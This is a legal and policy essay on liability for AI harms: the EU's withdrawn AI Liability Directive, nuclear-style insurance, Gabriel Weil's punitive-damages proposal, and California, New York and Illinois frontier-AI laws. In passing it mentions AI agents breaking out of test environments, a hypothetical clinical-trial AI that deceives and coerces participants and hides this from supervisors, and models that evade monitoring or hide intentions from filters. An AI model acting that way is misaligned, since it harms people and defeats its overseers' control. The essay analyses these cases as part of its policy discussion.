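### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This was just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have had some influence, but finds that the proposal was already in trouble. In May, the Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject it, according to Agence Europe's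 *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October, and in December the legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, blamed industry lobbyists for its withdrawal, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. His own political group had opposed the proposal, which opponents thought unnecessary alongside the AI Act. Voss replied that the AI Act is meant to prevent harm, not to deal with its aftermath, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, added that its fines do not compensate victims.

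The two sides also disagreed about fragmentation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Voss replied that Europe already has 27 liability laws, as quoted in Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Withdrawing the directive left those laws separate, though Virkkunen may be right that adopting it would not have unified them.

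The opponents' better argument was that lawmakers should wait to see which gaps remained once the AI Act's duties applied. Most of those duties did not yet apply in 2025, and they would often have determined whether a company was at fault. Waiting was reasonable, but the bookkeeper already faces a gap because the product directive expressly excludes her kind of loss.

The argument resumed on 22 October 2026, when the Parliament debated AI after several AI agents had broken out of test environments. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that the Commission again blamed national governments for the failure of the AI Liability Directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape the liability that the maker of an exploding phone charger faces. The new Product Liability Directive will soon make them liable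 for injuries, but it leaves a gap for harms such as unfair rejections and purely financial losses.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability for harm during development and testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The case for this is stronger, because a manufacturer can avoid liability under the product directive by proving that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service, which will often be true of a model that causes damage during a test. If a company uses an unreleased model for its own business in the EU, a claimant could argue that this counts as putting it into service. But the victims of such accidents are likely to be other companies, which the directive does not compensate. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said in the same debate that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

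### Harm that a user does to a stranger

The product directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, including people who never used it. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of somebody who exploits a security flaw. So if a burglar tricks an AI home assistant into unlocking the door and attacks a guest, the burglar's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the assistant was less secure than people are entitled to expect.

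It is much harder to call a product defective when it did what its user asked. The gunman in Florida allegedly planned his shooting with a chatbot's help. If this had happened in Europe after the new rules applied, the victim's widow could sue over his death, provided national law allows relatives to claim. The provider would argue that nobody calls a map defective because a burglar used it. Judges assess safety by foreseeable use, and the preamble mentions misuse by inattentive machine operators and children, not by murderers.

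She could reply that the way a company presents its product affects what the public may expect, so a provider that advertises a chatbot as refusing to help with violence must meet a higher standard. She could also argue that if a mandatory safety rule required that safeguard in order to prevent such deaths, the court would presume a defect if it was missing. But, like the widow in Florida, she would still have to show that the safeguard would have made a difference.

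A woman whom someone has made appear naked in a picture with an AI tool has a weaker claim under the directive. Humiliation and loss of privacy are not enough for a claim, but she might have one if she were diagnosed with depression as a result. The EU's new ban on systems that make such images could help her prove a defect, if a court accepted it as a safety rule that protects mental health. Most of the women in Grok's pictures suffered distress without a diagnosis, so they cannot claim under the directive.

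The Product Liability Directive helps victims least when someone removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. If that person sells the altered version, they become its manufacturer and are liable for it. If they instead use it privately to hurt someone, the original developer can argue that the defect arose after release, through a change outside its control. Unless the model was already unsafe at release, the victim can sue only the person who altered it, under ordinary tort law.

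The directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims from a fund, preferably one not financed by taxpayers.

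## Nuclear liability law and proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophes

American nuclear law, unlike Europe's product directive, has required companies to carry liability insurance since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Investors did not want to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and a bankrupt company could pay little compensation to people living near its plant.

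### How the nuclear scheme works

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a release of radiation, people living downwind can claim from the owner without having to find out who made the valve. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Claimants then have to prove little more than their losses and that the radiation caused them.

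Each plant must carry as much liability cover as insurers will sell, which is $500 million per site according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the policies. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, whichever plant had the accident. They can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough. The insurance and the owners' payments together come to about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge. Owners pay their shares only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the shares in full would take more than six years.

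The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress would have to decide whether to give victims more, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

The owner responsible for an accident that used up the whole fund would pay only a small share of the damages. Its insurers would pay the first $500 million, it would pay about $166 million for its own reactor, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay more than $15 billion. The owner would also lose its plant, but the threat of damages alone gives it only a weak reason to be careful. Licensing supplies much of the remaining incentive, because nobody may build or run a reactor without the permission of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The shared fund also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power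 Operations to inspect plants.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, has produced the most claims so far. Insurers had $140 million available at the time. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom later returned what they hadn't spent. They also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families, and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total, including legal costs, was about $71 million.

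The scheme worked well for an accident that used about half of the first layer. The second layer has never been used, and it might not be enough. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the difference a subsidy, because reactor owners would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a reliable source of money, which they would not get by suing a bankrupt company.

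In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) applies the nuclear precedent to AI losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. Trout would put more liability on developers than on the businesses that use their models, because those businesses can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

The shared fund would be harder to copy. There are only a handful of frontier developers. If five of them matched the nuclear fund, each would owe about $3.3 billion, which the largest could afford. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, each would owe $200 billion, probably while investors were selling shares in all five. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* supports no-fault liability for physical injuries from products such as autonomous vehicles, partly because those accidents happen independently of one another, which makes them insurable. The developers' losses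 from a disaster that made every frontier model look dangerous at once would not be independent.

### Charging developers for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that a cap on liability makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A cap weakens the incentive to take precautions, but nuclear regulators can make up for this because they know how to make a plant safe. Nobody yet knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

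He would make AI developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. They would also have to buy liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover a model nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy it.

Neither measure deals with a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for it. Weil would address this with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can afford to compensate, and the accident suggests that something far worse could have happened, the developer would also pay for the catastrophe it risked.

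Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. Nobody wanted the system to behave this way, and a system that had waited might have done much more damage. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

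However, that award is large enough only if the warning accident was certain to happen. If the chance of such an accident was 10%, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the two equal. In general, the award *A* has to be

*A* = *p* · *H* / *w*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* is its cost and *w* is the chance of a warning accident that the developer can pay for. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes the same point with ratios. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, he concedes, the awards are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks.

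### Whether a developer could pay

A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, about a third of annual US economic output, has an expected harm of $1 billion. If a warning accident has a 1% chance of happening, the award for it must be $100 billion to match that expected harm, or a little less if courts could still collect something after the catastrophe.

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The table compares the award with Anthropic's value and with that of a $50 billion start-up.

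| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed | Compared with $1.75 trillion | Compared with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 0.6% | 20% |
| 1% | $100 billion | 6% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | 57% | 20 times |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | Nearly 6 times | 200 times |

On paper, a company as valuable as Anthropic could pay as long as warning accidents were at least six times as common as catastrophes. Weil's proposal is therefore more practical for the largest developers than it was in 2024, when they were worth far less. It deters the start-up much less, since the start-up would be bankrupt in three of the table's four rows.

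Even a company with a high market value may not have the cash to pay such an award. Anthropic's share sale, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion, less than the $100 billion award. The company could pay partly in shares, as Clearview agreed to do, but the shares would be worth less after the accident. If their price halved, the award would equal 11% of the company's value instead of 6%.

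No company could pay an award that reflected the risk of human extinction. If a court valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. A 1-in-10,000 chance of it would be an expected harm of $8 trillion, and the award after a warning accident that had a 1% chance of happening would be $800 trillion. A developer that expected to pay the full award would not release the model, which is the right result. But the award could not force that decision, because the company would lose everything it had whether the award was $2 trillion or $800 trillion. Deterrence would therefore depend entirely on the insurance requirement.

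Insurers would probably refuse to cover an award of $100 billion, which is 200 times the most coverage they will sell to a nuclear plant, even after almost seventy years of experience with reactors. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find it impossible to price an unprecedented risk. California and New York also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change that rule.

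If no insurer sold the cover, the requirement would in effect ban models from any developer without enormous capital of its own. Weil would accept this, on the grounds that a developer that cannot convince anyone its model is safe should not deploy it. But the public would learn little from such a ban about which models were dangerous, because insurers without enough data might refuse to cover safe models as well as dangerous ones.

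Where insurance is available, insurers can act as private regulators by charging careless developers higher premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the extent of developers' liability limits this influence, and finds that no-fault liability generally strengthens it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that the cost of insurance could make strict liability harm the people it is meant to protect.

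### Punishing a company for what did not happen

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that most claimants harmed by AI could not prove either. State courts or legislatures could relax that requirement. The US Supreme Court's constitutional limits would be harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the clinical trial participants would receive 200 times theirs.

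The Court has sometimes allowed more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more than it did. That supports Weil's argument, but the potential victim was a party to the case. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Almost everyone threatened by a global catastrophe would be outside the case, so an award based on the danger to all of them would probably be overturned on appeal.

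A legislature could instead impose a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. This would avoid giving a hundred people a huge windfall. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests a partial version, in which some of the punitive damages would go into a fund for AI safety.

A jury would still have to estimate the risk. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when the true chance was 1 in 10,000, an award that should have been $100 billion would be $1 trillion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. The reply is fair, but jurors who have just seen an accident may also overrate the chance of a worse one. A regulator can revise a mistaken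 rule the next year, but by then a mistaken trillion-dollar award may already have destroyed the company.

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, compares the plan with a rival proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson would multiply ordinary damages by a fixed factor for each of several danger signs, such as a system that had been improving itself. If the factor were four, a developer would pay 1,024 times the ordinary damages for an accident with five signs. Jurors would have to decide only which signs were present, which is easier than estimating a probability. But whoever chose the factor would be making that estimate for them before seeing any accident.

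### What the award would reward

Punitive damages can also encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose the developer in the table adds a filter that catches clumsy misbehaviour but does nothing about a system that hides its intentions until it can do great damage. The filter cuts the chance of a warning accident from 1% to 0.1%. If courts still award $100 billion, the developer's expected bill falls from $1 billion to $100 million, although the public is in as much danger as before. To correct for this, the courts would have to notice that warnings had become rarer and raise the award to $1 trillion.

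If the developer instead funded research that halved the chance of catastrophe but left warning accidents as common as before, the research would be worth $500 million to the public. The developer would gain nothing from it unless a jury could tell that the risk had fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 and halved the award. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may not reduce the largest risks to the same extent. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but a developer that pays only after visible accidents has an obvious reason to look for the cheapest ways of preventing them, even if those do less to reduce the largest risks.

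In *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), the economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua use a formal model to study products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. They find that making producers pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it reduces spending on research. This finding supports Weil's basic idea. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can even bring about the best outcome when research reduces the AI's general risk.

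Liability cannot do this when the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In the version of their model published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then perform better than liability. This result concerns incentives in a simplified market, so it doesn't show that a real agency would know where to set the limit.

### Whether courts or regulators should lead

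Weil doubts this, among other things. His critics agree that tort law should apply to frontier developers but disagree with him about how much it can do. Van der Merwe and colleagues want it to fill gaps until regulation arrives and to support that regulation afterwards. They like that courts judge each case on its facts, which suits a changing technology, and that companies find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But lawsuits can take years or decades, most end in settlements that create no precedent, and no individual can sue over harms such as election interference.

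They also worry that if ten developers estimate the danger of similar models, the one that most underestimates it will be the most eager to release, because it expects to pay the least. Weil answers that an insurer would assess the risk more cautiously, and that legislators could announce the rules before any case reaches court. He admits that this is partly regulation.

Critics and supporters of strict liability also read existing law differently. Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a set of questions in negligence cases. If he hits someone with his SUV, he writes, a court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability when someone got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

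Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article, disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that ordinary negligence law already covers developers and that releasing a model can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Instead, the developers say that they took reasonable precautions.

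Negligence also covers more cases than product liability. If a thief steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people, or a model escapes during an internal test, the developer has not sold or distributed anything, so American product liability law and Europe's directive would usually not apply.

Ramakrishnan is probably right about what courts could do, but Weil has a point about how they will decide cases. Judges and juries lean on industry practice, which may be poor in a young field. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, however, thinks it is premature to rely on tort law for AI while the norms are unsettled. Weil (2025) replied to this view in *The case for AI liability*. The main attraction of strict liability here is that it avoids the question of norms.

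Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's finding that a firm unable to pay in full has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no reason to prefer a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster to a 1% chance of a $5 trillion one. Weil's punitive damages partly solve this problem, because after a warning accident, a jury that could tell the two risks apart would make the riskier choice five times as expensive. This solution, like much of Weil's plan, depends on there being enough warning accidents.

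The two also differ over how to treat benefits. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model able to find security flaws. The model may help a few attackers and many more defenders, but strict liability would charge the developer for the attacks without crediting it for the defence. Weil would rather subsidise such benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm. This is neater in theory, but a government would have to work out who had avoided which attacks.

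They disagree most sharply about who understands the risks. Weil makes the same argument for liability as Shavell, that companies understand their own risks better than officials do. He adds that regulators can make every company adopt an established precaution but are bad at making companies look for new ones. In his view, a developer that expects to pay for the risk will use what it knows to reduce it.

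Ramakrishnan replies that liability also gives a company reasons not to investigate dangers. A test that reveals a danger becomes evidence for the next claimant, and knowing about the danger can expose the company to punitive damages. Weil's plan could make this worse. An internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would be the claimant's best evidence for a $100 billion award, so the company's lawyers would not want it written. A developer might even publish a model for anyone to download so that victims would find it harder to trace an attack to that model.

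Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that failed to hire independent investigators, or make their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants the law to require that developers investigate their risks and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do.

The critics have the better case on this point. Weil is right that no agency can write a set of rules that guarantees a safe model. But an agency can require a developer to test for particular dangers and report the results without knowing how to guarantee safety. Those results would also help insurers and juries make the estimates that Weil's plan requires.

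Weil himself lists further limits. A company that publishes its methods may push its rivals into releasing something dangerous, and no court would trace the resulting harm back to the company that published. Judgments are also hard to enforce against developers abroad. Weil (2024) adds in *The Limits of Liability* that damages have little influence on government officials, so liability would be a weak tool if governments took over the leading laboratories.

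### Asking a court to stop a catastrophe

Under Weil's plan, a developer that can pay for the risk may take it without the consent of the people it endangers, even though they might refuse a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at any price. A property rule would protect them better, and its closest equivalent in existing law is an injunction against releasing the system.

A federal court will hear such a case only if the claimant has standing. She must face a real injury that the defendant is responsible for and that a court order could prevent. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, filed in 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until the government had studied its dangers. They feared it might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would destroy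 the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small to trigger the environmental law they relied on. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative and the US government did not control the collider.

Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. It held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even when that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

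A case against an American AI developer would avoid one of Wagner's problems, because the court could give the developer orders. It might also overcome the objection that the danger is speculative. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical because an expert estimate implied that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result. A small risk can therefore be enough to sue over if there is a credible estimate of it. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider safe, whereas many AI researchers and some developers' chief executives have publicly said that AI could be catastrophic, but a general warning is not an estimate of the risk from a particular model.

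The claimant would then have to persuade the judge to act before a full trial. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, put the test into a formula in 1986. The judge should grant a temporary injunction if

*P* · *H*c > (1 − *P*) · *H*d

where *P* is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, *H*c is the harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses, and *H*d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants the order. Suppose that the claimant may count the danger to everyone, so that wrongly allowing the release costs $1 billion in expected harm, and that a delay would cost the developer $2 billion. The claimant would need a better than two-thirds chance of winning.

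If the feared catastrophe is extinction, with an expected harm of $8 trillion, a 1-in-4,000 chance of winning would be enough to justify stopping the activity. Anyone who alleged a large enough disaster could then stop almost anything, including the collider. Courts therefore have good reason to demand evidence of the danger before they consider its size, even though they may ignore a real but hard-to-measure risk as a result.

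Judges have sometimes closed a dangerous business before it hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a state-licensed chemical waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and let the chemicals escape. The court found serious harm highly probable, and a 1-in-10,000 risk would fall far short of that standard.

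Victims of a warning accident would have much better evidence, but they might not be able to use it to get a court to stop the use of an AI system. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. A participant in Weil's clinical trial would face the same difficulty if she asked a federal court to take the AI system out of use everywhere.

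A claimant who wins a temporary order must normally also give security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. A judge can set a low figure, but few people could offer even a small part of $2 billion. Outsiders also usually learn about a new model only when the company announces it, which may be the day of its release. A public official could get around most of these obstacles if a legislature gave her the power to demand test results and to go to court without showing that she was personally in danger.

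## American state laws on frontier developers, from SB 1047 to Illinois

California's legislature tried to create such an official in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have let the state's attorney general read the safety plans of companies that trained the most expensive AI models, and sue those companies before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but those laws mainly require developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

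### A duty of reasonable care

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Developers could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

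Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on safeguards that cut the chance of someone using its model to start an epidemic that does $1 trillion of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguards would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Reasonable care would therefore require the safeguards if a court accepted the estimates.

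Tort law already imposes this duty, but normally only an injured person can enforce it, and only after the injury. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release. If the developer's violation had caused harm, the attorney general could have recovered damages, punitive damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had unreasonably set up to avoid paying.

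A court judging the developer's care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer in court but would not have guaranteed that it won.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any rules to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

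Newsom's strongest point was about evidence. In 2024 nobody could say with much confidence what reasonable care for a frontier model required, and a judge would have had to decide. His point about deployment settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous whoever deploys it. He also objected to singling out large models, but on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed a law that also selects models by the computing power used to train them and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue.

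### Publishing a plan and following it

That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of its internal use.

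The legislators wrote in their findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but did not make it a legal duty. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among its opponents.

New York took a similar path. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed this prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More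 Closely with California Law* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The remaining provisions of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's law. They are somewhat stricter, requiring large developers to describe their practices "in detail" and report serious incidents faster. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act at the developers' expense and can write rules that add to what developers must report or publish.

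Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

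| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
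| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Victims' suits under the act | Not provided for | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers will probably follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere, since they release the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

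The acts require a developer to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, only if the event causes death, injury or the kind of mass harm they define as catastrophic. The only warning sign that developers must report when no one has been injured is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This gap matters for catastrophic risk because a thief could hold a stolen frontier model for months before the developer had to report the theft under these laws.

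The main penalties also apply only to large developers. A start-up valued by investors at $50 billion, but with only $400 million in sales last year, must report serious incidents but would owe no civil penalty for failing to do so. Yet Shavell's problem of judgment-proof firms is worst for companies like this one.

### What the published plan is worth

Under these laws, the developer in the example can decide whether to spend the $100 million. If its framework promises the safeguards and it skips them, it owes at most $1 million for a first violation, but it owes nothing if the framework never mentions them and describes its approach truthfully. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours of sales, and for one with $50 billion it is about ten minutes. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise the company to promise little. A developer can also weaken its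 framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Auditors in Illinois must check whether a developer has published what the act requires and done what it published. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass every audit. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with a section that included the duty of reasonable care.

These laws do benefit the public. Before SB 53, developers did not have to publish anything. Officials can now compare one developer's plan with another's and see when a company abandons a commitment. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the authorities, and in California they can sue an employer that retaliates. All three acts also prohibit developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models.

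Published plans may matter most in ordinary lawsuits. All three acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so the families of people killed in the epidemic could still sue the developer for negligence. A company's own safety rules do not usually settle what the law requires of it, but a jury may consider them. If the developer promised four weeks of testing and released the model after one, the families would have a document showing what its own experts had thought necessary. They might get further in California, where a court generally presumes negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that departs from its framework violates the act. The developer would reply that only the attorney general may enforce the act.

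A vague framework wouldn't necessarily protect the developer either, because the families could compare it with competitors' frameworks. Even if the whole industry were careless, a court could find the developer liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time. Judge Hand held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

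Developers know which documents to file, but no official can tell them how safe a model has to be. A company that has met every duty in all three states can still lose a negligence case, and it will learn what reasonable care required only when a jury decides. Developers can reasonably ask for a clear standard and for some protection in court if they meet it. In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that offered developers protection in court without setting a clear safety standard.

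### The Illinois bill to shield developers

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, filed in February 2026, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a report on each model. The bill would have set no penalty for a developer that published nothing. It defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by conduct of an AI system that would be a crime if a person did it.

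The shield would have applied only to the largest disasters. If a model helped someone release a gas that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue for negligence, and at $10 million per death the developer might owe $990 million. If the gas killed 100 people, the developer would owe nothing. Weil's proposal is almost the reverse, because a developer would pay extra when an accident shows that it risked something far worse.

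Under an ordinary compliance defence, a regulator writes the standard a company has to meet, but SB 3444 would have left most of that to the developer. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. The developer had to follow the protocol only until it released the model, so failing to monitor the model afterwards would apparently not have ended its immunity. The developer in the example could have left the $100 million safeguards out of its protocol and remained immune after the epidemic. The families would have had to prove recklessness, perhaps with a memo showing that managers knew of the danger and went ahead. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks would then have been especially relevant.

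A developer with a protocol of the kind the bill described could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the safety requirements under the EU's AI Act, or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The agency would not have had to approve the models.

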